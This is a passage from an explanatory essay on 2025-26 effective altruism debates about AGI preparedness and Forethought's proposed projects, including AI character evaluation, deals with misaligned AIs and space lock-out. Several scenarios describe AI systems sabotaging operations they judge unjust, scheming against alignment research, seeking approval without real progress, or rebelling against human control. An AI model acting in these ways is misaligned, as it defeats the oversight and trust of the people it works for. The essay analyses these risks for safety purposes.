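MacAskill conceded that his case might look weak to someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely, since little else would then seem to matter. Ord replied that it might not be weak even then. If takeover has a 90% chance, and a world that avoids it has a 90% chance of squandering most of its potential anyway, the chance of a near-best future is 10% of 10%, or 1%. MacAskill offered a less favourable example, in which takeover still has a 90% chance but the other problems remove only half of the remaining value.

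| | Ord's example | MacAskill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 5% |
| Takeover risk eliminated | 10% | 50% |
| Other problems eliminated | 10% | 10% |
| Both halved | 30.25% | about 41% |

In Ord's example, halving both problems is three times as good as solving either one. In MacAskill's example, eliminating takeover risk gives a better result than halving both problems (50% versus 41%), but he thinks halving both would probably be easier. The multiplication is the same as in MacAskill's model of survival and flourishing.

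But nobody choosing a career can halve either problem, and the two examples differ for small steps. In Ord's example, removing a hundredth of either problem brings the same gain. In MacAskill's, removing a hundredth of the takeover risk adds 0.45 percentage points, nine times the 0.05 points gained by removing a hundredth of the other loss. If effort were equally productive on both problems and its returns never diminished, people who accepted MacAskill's numbers should work only on takeover until the risk had fallen from 90% to 10%.

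High takeover risk therefore doesn't automatically defeat the case for the other areas. Someone who accepts MacAskill's less favourable numbers can still prioritise those areas, but only if they believe that an extra person there would remove about nine times as large a share of the problem as an extra person in alignment would. That is possible when alignment has well-funded training programmes and the other areas have hardly anyone, but it depends on how tractable the neglected problems are.

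### Dai's case for a long pause

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk and philosophy, doubted that anyone could solve these problems in the time available. Protecting AI welfare may require an understanding of consciousness. Resisting AI persuasion may require a theory of how philosophical reasoning works, and work in comparable fields has taken decades. Advanced AI may also favour concentrated power in ways that no policy can fix. He thought at least one of the problems would probably remain at an unacceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades.

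He also worried that, in a movement, people whose jobs and status depended on having promising solutions would tend to overrate those solutions, and might make it harder to build agreement on a pause.

MacAskill replied that the aim should be to improve the odds, with or without a full solution. He supports slowing an intelligence explosion, but thinks the early months of delay are worth the most. If the value of delay rises with the logarithm of its length, every doubling brings the same gain, so going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from one decade to two. The shorter delay is far easier to achieve. He thinks the real curve probably favours short delays even more, because the gain from solving a problem is limited.

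Dai answered that several problems must all go right, which changes the shape of the curve. To illustrate, he used this function for the chance of solving one problem after a pause of $x$ years:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,1+x/10}}$$

The chance of failure starts at 50% and halves every decade. If four independent problems each follow this curve, the chance of solving them all is $f(x)^4$.

| Length of pause | One problem | All four problems |
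|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

For one problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 12.5. For all four problems, the first decade adds about 25 points and the second about 27, so stopping after ten years would miss the more valuable decade. Returns then fall to about 19 points in the third decade.

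The speed of the work matters more than the number of problems. On Dai's curve for a single problem, going from six months to a year adds less than 2 percentage points, while going from one decade to two adds 12.5. This contradicts MacAskill's logarithm even without multiplying the chances for several problems together. If the chance of failure halved every month instead, six months would bring the chance of solving all four problems to about 97%, and MacAskill would be right about short delays. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI systems could compress decades of philosophical and political work into months.

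MacAskill wants people to prepare for that by training AI to work on these problems sooner and by ensuring that decision-makers listen to the results. Dai objected that people have only their own judgement to assess progress in philosophy, and that it may be easier for an AI to win their approval than to make real progress. More computing power would not fix this. It is the most serious difficulty in the exchange, because several areas on MacAskill's list depend on moral or philosophical questions that no experiment can settle.

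Other commenters asked why MacAskill's list did not include a pause. Michael Dickens argued in April 2026 that groundwork for a pause, such as international agreements, defined red lines and chip tracking, deserved at least as much priority as the causes on the list.

MacAskill had explained his position in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that February. He favored slowing down or pausing when AI reaches roughly human level and starts to automate AI research, because that period is the fastest and most dangerous, and because people could by then study much more relevant systems. He thought banning new training runs now would be counterproductive. Less scrupulous companies would catch up with the leaders while everyone kept stockpiling chips, so progress could be more abrupt once somebody broke the ban. He thought limiting the supply of chips was more promising, though it has some of the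 same problems.

MacAskill prefers cheaper measures that governments are more likely to adopt. For example, the United States could require each leading AI company to have a constitution that sets out what its AI should do, and to give the government strong evidence that the AI follows it and has no hidden goals. But he agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that people should prepare for a later pause, and he himself mentioned tracking computing power. He and Dickens largely agree about this preparation, which could easily be added to the existing list of sixteen entries. It may also be urgent, given how quickly Anthropic was automating its own AI research by August 2026.

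### Doubts about the work and the workers

RobertM, who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, argued that superintelligence will take control of the future from humans, for good or ill. If so, most of the list matters only if it helps to produce a friendly superintelligence. He thought the world was unlikely to lose between a tenth and nine-tenths of its potential value, which leaves little for the other areas to improve. Another commenter, calebp, thought that work on democracy, persuasion and coups was probably more valuable than more alignment work. For calebp, much depends on whether AI can usefully help with strategy and coordination before progress becomes too fast to steer. If it can, the people and institutions in charge at that point will still matter.

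The commenter cb accepted that the new areas might be as important as AI safety but thought them much harder to work in, because there are few mentors and little feedback. An early mistake could therefore send a whole field in the wrong direction without anyone noticing. cb added that the thoughtful people best able to cope with this could also do excellent work in AI safety, and suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. cb advised keeping these areas in mind as a possible move in three or four years, which in practice is close to MacAskill's advice. They disagree more about whether the next strong recruit should enter these areas now.

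Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment, worried about how EA would define the problems, because effective altruists tend to judge actions by their consequences for individuals and may miss changes in culture or in the structures through which power operates. He didn't think he would press a button that doubled the number of people in all these areas if the recruits tended to think this way. Dai added that a movement for especially altruistic people may attract those who are too certain about ethics. MacAskill replied that EA should not be the only hub, but that almost nobody else was doing the work. He added that early alignment research was worth having even though it came almost entirely from EA and closely related communities.

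Benjamin M. pointed out that AI ethicists and others outside EA had already been working on some of these problems, and gave AI and democracy as his clearest example. This weakens the claim that the problems are neglected where established fields already study them, but much less so for making deals with AI systems or governing other star systems. Involving people from those fields might also partly address Raymond D's worry, since they would bring different assumptions.

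### What changed in 2026

Several people in influential positions welcomed the essay. Claire Zabel, who in 2022 had advised recruiters to talk more about existential risk and less about EA, now agreed that the shift had gone too far. Eli Rose, whose team at Open Philanthropy funded new fields, said the team was open to funding more of the areas on MacAskill's list than it received applications for. This suggests that a shortage of people with workable plans held these fields back more than a shortage of money did.

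CEA's main priority remained growth. Li and colleagues reported that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%, and set a goal of 10–15% for 2026. Zachary Robinson wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) that CEA's other goals were a better brand and more varied funding. CEA had chosen this strategy for 2025 and 2026 before MacAskill's essay appeared. Its growth figures cover activity such as attendance, clicks and jobs, so they don't measure whether EA is any nearer to his 15%.

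MacAskill hoped the Forum would become a natural place to discuss AGI preparedness, but staff cuts made that harder. The number of people who logged in rose by 1% in 2025 after two years of decline, while CEA more than halved the staff time it spent on the site. Most of 2025 had passed before MacAskill's essay came out, so little of its effect would show in these figures. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, the departing head of the team explained that she had wanted a steady supply of good writing from a small group of strong contributors, but this did not fit CEA's goals at the time, so the team concentrated on growth.

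More money was available by then. Wiblin (2026) reported in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* that donations to effective charities had grown by 40–50% in a year to about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) directed over $1 billion in 2025 and nearly tripled the funding available through its effective giving and careers programme. Neither total shows how much went to the new areas.

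MacAskill also wanted people in the older causes to plan for AI, for instance by asking how the transition could benefit the global poor. Ten months later, Conrad (2026) argued in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that EA grantmakers outside catastrophic risk were still doing too little to prepare. Conrad, who funds work on alternative proteins, was about 70% confident in some version of this claim.

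By February 2026 MacAskill was putting less emphasis on his appeal as a plan for the movement's institutions. He told 80,000 Hours that he cared about how people think and had no attachment to the words "effective altruism". He compared this to believing that women should have the vote without calling himself a suffragette. If the ideas spread without the label, many people who take up this work may never appear in EA's statistics. They would still need something specific to work on, and in March he and Moorhouse published *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*.

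## From research agenda to projects: character, epistemics, digital minds and space (2026)

The list, titled *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* in Forethought's newsletter, describes eight projects that someone could start now. Forethought ranked them roughly by how excited it was about each, though its staff disagreed somewhat about the order.

| Rank | Project | What it would do |
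|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI character evaluation | Compare how AI systems behave under stress with what their developers have promised |
| 2 | Automated macrostrategy | Make AI better at strategic and philosophical reasoning |
| 3 | AI security assessment | Look for sabotage and backdoors in AI models |
| 4 | Enabling deals | Broker agreements between people and possibly misaligned AI systems |
| 5 | Tools for collective epistemics | Improve how a whole society forms its beliefs |
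| 6 | Tools for coordination | Help parties to negotiate, and to verify deals without exposing secrets |
| 7 | Space governance institute | Study space policy independently of the space companies |
| 8 | Coalition of AI scientists | Organise joint action if AI developers cross agreed red lines |

### The character of AI systems

Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* compares today's AI companies to a recruiter choosing the personalities of humanity's whole future workforce. Some of these AI workers will face decisions that used to depend on a few people's consciences. In 1991, Soviet coup plotters ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems hold such posts, whether a coup succeeds could depend on what their developers trained them to refuse.

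Training an AI to obey the law may not be enough. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a general asks an AI managing the build-up of a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and able to break the law. The AI complies, because its training forbids it to break the law itself but not to create systems that would. Giving an AI a stronger conscience can also backfire. In another scenario, an AI decides that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it, and the government switches to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. Forethought would rather have companies settle the rules in advance with a broad coalition of people who hold real power.

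Companies may have little choice about their models' character, though. Customers reward helpful and perhaps flattering assistants, armed forces want systems that do not refuse orders, and determined users can get around a model's ethical constraints by splitting up a task or retraining the model. Forethought accepts that this considerably limits what work on character can achieve. But it argues that competition still leaves companies some freedom, as the differences between Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok show, and that an intelligence explosion may move too fast for markets to eliminate choices that put a company at only a slight disadvantage.

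Its reply about rare events is stronger. Hardly anyone picks an assistant for how it would behave in a constitutional crisis, so a company can improve that behavior at almost no commercial cost. But ordinary use won't reveal whether the improvement worked, which is the best reason to test it deliberately.

Early choices might also persist. People used to AI with ethical commitments may be horrified by a system that helps with anything legal, which is what people used to AI as a pure instrument may expect. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, James Tillman of Forethought identifies four sources of inertia: training data, company processes, user habits and public expectations. He wants companies to make later changes easier. If they did, today's choices would matter less, so the possibility that choices persist is at least as much a reason to stay flexible as to choose any particular character.

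Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (March 2026) proposes that AI should sometimes act unprompted to benefit people other than its user. For example, an AI planning a housing development might point out a flood risk and suggest better drainage. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows a limited amount of this. OpenAI's model specification forbids its assistant from adopting the good of society as an independent goal, although in Forethought's experience OpenAI's models are more public-spirited than the document implies.

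A company could use such drives to spread its own opinions, or to turn users against regulation. Forethought therefore wants the drives to be uncontroversial and public. To limit the risk of takeover, it prefers habits that apply in particular situations, such as warning users when the stakes are high, over a general goal of making the world better. These habits would rank below being honest and accepting human correction.

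Another drawback of good citizenship is that it makes evidence of misalignment harder to interpret. If an AI sabotaged alignment research, it might be scheming, or it might believe that the research would help someone install hidden loyalties. Forethought suggests that AI companies release good-citizen AIs to the public but use more purely obedient ones internally, where sabotage would be most dangerous. But one of the main threats in the coups report was that company leaders would plant hidden loyalties. An internal AI that refuses to help them but never volunteers a warning is a weaker safeguard than a good citizen.

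The requirement to be uncontroversial also gives little guidance in the cases that matter most. In Forethought's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (October 2026), Tom Davidson imagines one such case and offers no solution. A general orders an automated army corps to secure the Capitol and presents a memorandum from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The AI thinks the legal reasoning is unsound. It may assist a coup if it complies, but refusing would put its own reading of the law above that of the authorised body.

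An independent evaluator could at least establish what existing systems would do. Forethought wants one that tests them in long conversations and among other AI systems, then holds companies to their published specifications. Independence may be hard to achieve. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complains that many supposedly independent evaluators share people and effective altruist money, and have close ties to the industry. One of his examples is an evaluator whose chief executive previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a grant adviser that also recommends Forethought to donors. A new evaluator would benefit from funders outside this circle. Shared funding doesn't prove that an evaluation is biased, but judging character depends more on values than testing for software bugs does.

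### Tools for better judgement

In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt published *AI Tools for Existential Security* through Forethought. It argued that people should speed up the kinds of AI that would help society cope with other kinds of AI. These include tools that improve judgement, help groups cooperate, or address specific risks. People could speed them up by collecting relevant training data, making the tools easier to adopt and securing computing power for them. Even a small speed-up could matter if it brought a tool into use before the problem it addresses arises.

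In early 2026 Forethought followed this with design sketches of particular products, covering collective epistemics, strategic awareness and "angel-on-the-shoulder" tools (*Sitemap*, 2026). One of the most concrete ideas is a reliability tracker for public figures. It would collect a person's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, check each against what happened, and combine the results into a rating. Forethought suggests starting with the predictions of well-known pundits. The developer could earn money by selling ratings of corporate statements to financial firms. Most of the benefit would come from people being more careful because they expect a machine to check their claims.

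A bad rating could do harm on the same scale. Suppose one pundit makes 100 predictions that nearly everyone agrees with and gets 95 right, while another makes 20 against the consensus and gets 12 right. A simple percentage puts the first far ahead, although the second has probably told the public more. Under that scoring, pundits would soon learn to predict only the obvious. Forethought wants the tracker to give people credit for making predictions at all, but somebody still has to decide how much a bold one earns. The AI will also misread some vague promises and jokes, and if everyone uses the same tracker, they will all inherit the same mistakes. Voters may not notice a bad rating the way traders who lost money on it would.

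Forethought also expects "AI chiefs of staff" that run much of a person's life to become common within a year or two. It wants someone to build one that helps people act on their more considered preferences. The designer would have to guess which preferences those are, and the product could nudge millions of people towards the designer's views.

Automated macrostrategy faces a similar difficulty, because questions in strategy and philosophy rarely have answers that anyone can check. Forethought suggests paying people such as philosophy graduate students to rate arguments. One such dataset already exists, but Forethought thinks useful training would probably need dozens of times more ratings. An AI trained on these ratings would learn what the raters found convincing, which again raises Wei Dai's worry that winning approval is easier than making progress.

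Success is easier to judge for coordination tools, because the parties can see whether they reached a deal. An AI could inspect the secret weapons programmes of two rival states and report only whether each was keeping to a treaty. Both sides would need to be sure nobody had tampered with the AI, so this project depends on the security assessments ranked third.

### Rights for AI systems, and deals with them

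If AI systems have interests, people may owe them something. People may also need to live with AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals, whether or not those systems can suffer. Forethought has developed more detailed proposals for the second problem. In August 2026, Forethought's *Careers* still listed AI rights as a topic of interest, separate from the organisation's main work to date.

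*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) makes the central proposal on deals with AIs: developers should train AI systems to be risk-averse, so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the one before. A misaligned AI has little reason not to rebel if people will modify it or shut it down anyway. Regular payments, which it could spend on its own goals, would give it something to lose. But an AI with a fair chance of seizing everything might demand an enormous payment unless it were risk-averse.

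An AI that values resources by their square root would choose a certain 30 units over a 50% chance of 100 units, because the certain option has a value of $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ and the gamble has an expected value of $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$. An AI that values resources linearly would take the gamble, because its expected value is 50 units.

Square-root preferences would not be enough to prevent a takeover, however, because the prize is so large. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a function with an upper limit:

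$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

Here $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a few hundred dollars brings the AI close to the maximum of 1, and the rest of the universe adds almost nothing. If a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, it cooperates when

$$p(1 - e^{-\alpha x}) > q$$

where $x$ is the payment, $p$ is the chance that people pay as promised, and $q$ is the chance that a rebellion succeeds. The table shows the payment needed when a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. The $394 and $3.94 million are Thornley and MacAskill's figures, and the others follow from the same reasoning.

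| How the AI values resources | If payment is certain | If payment has a 51% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 50% of the universe | 98% of the universe |
| By their square root | 25% of the universe | 96% of the universe |
| With a limit, $\alpha = 0.01$ | $69 | $394 |
| With a limit, $\alpha = 0.000001$ | $0.69 million | $3.94 million |

These are total values. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, $394 amounts to about ten cents a day. Developers have to get the level of risk aversion roughly right, because an AI that is too risk-averse might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger but less certain wage.

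No payment is large enough to deter an AI that thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their word. The scheme therefore fails for AI systems powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning. Thornley and MacAskill hope to use it earlier, by paying weaker systems to reveal that they are misaligned and to help align their successors. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this would remove the warning shots that early, failed rebellions might provide. The reply was that an AI offering compelling evidence of its misalignment in return for money would be just as good a warning, without the damage. This works only if some misaligned systems accept the offer.

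Training is the weakest part of the proposal, because nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world to see whether it declines. Developers would have to train on small gambles and hope that the AI's risk aversion extended to large ones. Thornley and MacAskill admit that current training methods are imprecise, but they are cautiously optimistic because many different degrees of risk aversion would work.

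The other requirement is trust. MacAskill told Wiblin that people should build institutions that can make credible contracts with AI systems. The broker ranked fourth on the list would be one such institution, and its first job would be to establish a record of paying.

The scheme does not settle what AI systems deserve. If they matter morally, training them to be content with ten cents a day and then paying them only that seems unfair. Partly for this reason, Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens to thousands of times the minimum. But we can't determine what a worker is owed from a wage that depends on preferences the employer chose, so deals do not replace work on rights.

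### Locking others out of space

Forethought's main question about space in 2026 was whether the first country or company to expand there could keep everyone else out. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (October 2026), Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought consider two ways of doing so, one of which is to occupy the best orbits and lunar sites. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion, or 5–7%, to the cost of a rival programme of about $1 trillion, and that a determined rival would pay the extra.

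The leader could also destroy rivals' rockets at launch, using interceptors stationed in orbit. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that this would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford that, and it is already pursuing Golden Dome, a missile defence system with similar capabilities. Rivals might respond by launching many rockets at once, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. The estimate is based on today's fixed launch sites, so new sites would raise the cost.

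Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argue that Russia and China could easily find highly effective countermeasures to space-based interceptors. They are discussing missile defence, though, and a rocket on a known launch pad may be an easier target than a missile. Still, a system that China could get round would be a poor way to exclude it permanently.

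Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse give about a 10% chance that space leaves the balance of power much as it is on Earth. They give about an 85% chance that the first mover gains a big lead that a well-resourced rival could still close, with lock-out adding a little. They give the remaining 5% or so to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning complete domination without effective opposition.

A 5% chance of domination easily justifies some specialist work. It would meet MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.1% threshold for a grand challenge if domination reduced the future's value by just 2%. But the most likely outcome leaves time to catch up, which makes space less urgent than power grabs on Earth. Forethought is much less confident about space than about the rest of its list, because space might matter only late in an intelligence explosion. Orbital weapons are the exception, because a country that builds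 interceptors for defence will have much of what it needs for lock-out, whatever it intended. Parrack said in a podcast for Forethought that he expected the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor of Forethought look much further ahead, proposing that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent guardian able to overpower its colony and enforce a narrow universal code. They list lock-in as a drawback, and it is a serious one because the guardians would copy themselves into every later probe.

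### Who would carry out the projects

When the list came out, Forethought was actively working on only two of the eight projects, character evaluation and space governance. It was running a six-month fellowship on space with three full-time scholars. Most of the other projects need a founder. The coalition of AI scientists has the clearest deadline, because researchers have power over their employers only while they are hard to replace. The pace of automation at Anthropic suggests that they may not be hard to replace for long.

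Forethought's team page showed fourteen people in November 2026, nine of them researchers. Jessica McCurdy is Head of Foundry. The page doesn't explain the role, but the name suggests a unit for starting new organisations, which most items on the list lack.

Forethought's baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026 covered about 13 full-time staff, and an expanded budget of $5.1 million covered about 16. Both work out at roughly $320,000 per person, including programmes and overheads. Late in 2025 Forethought had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on the baseline budget. It asked donors for $2.4 million to continue at that level until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. Longview and Coefficient Giving endorsed Forethought and recommended it to donors in their networks. Forethought was still recruiting operations staff in August 2026, so it probably expected to continue into 2027,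 but this is weak evidence of how much of the $3.9 million it raised.

Forethought's most tangible claim of influence outside its work on coups is that its research led to the creation of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm. The fund's founder, Geoff Ralston, is a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Forethought does not describe how its research led to the fund, and the fund's existence doesn't show that its investments have made AI safer. Forethought also says its researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of advanced AI with more than a hundred authors. That suggests other experts take them seriously, but with so many authors it is weak evidence that they changed the conclusions. Forethought's third claim is that its work on AI tools informed a fellowship call by the Future of Life Foundation. This claim is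 modest and fits the theory of change well, since a fellowship can produce founders for the projects on the list.

### The return to alignment

Several of Forethought's 2026 papers, including *Risk-Averse AIs*, are about alignment or the control of misaligned AI. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* is partly a response to that year's incidents with misaligned agents, including the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Parrack takes the safety case for slowing AI research as given and asks whether the United States would lose its lead over China. He thinks it probably would not, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast, according to Forethought's summary. The American company could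 give up some of that speed and still keep pace.

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (November 2026), Cotton-Barratt distinguishes running experiments, working out what alignment means and how to measure it, and making particular systems more aligned. He expects AI companies to automate the experiments without special encouragement, because they require much the same skills as making AI more capable. The conceptual work is harder to automate because it gives no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt suggests curated training data, benchmarks and software that gets more out of existing models. Forethought proposed the same methods for automating macrostrategy, so one project could serve both purposes.

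Forethought therefore also works on alignment, and the label "beyond alignment" is misleading if it is taken to mean otherwise. AI takeover was among the grand challenges from the start, and better reasoning about questions without checkable answers would help with nearly all the challenges. The return to alignment complicates MacAskill's appeal to new recruits, which relied on the other areas being far more neglected than alignment. Paying AI systems to cooperate may be just as neglected as space law, but Forethought has to argue this for each idea separately.
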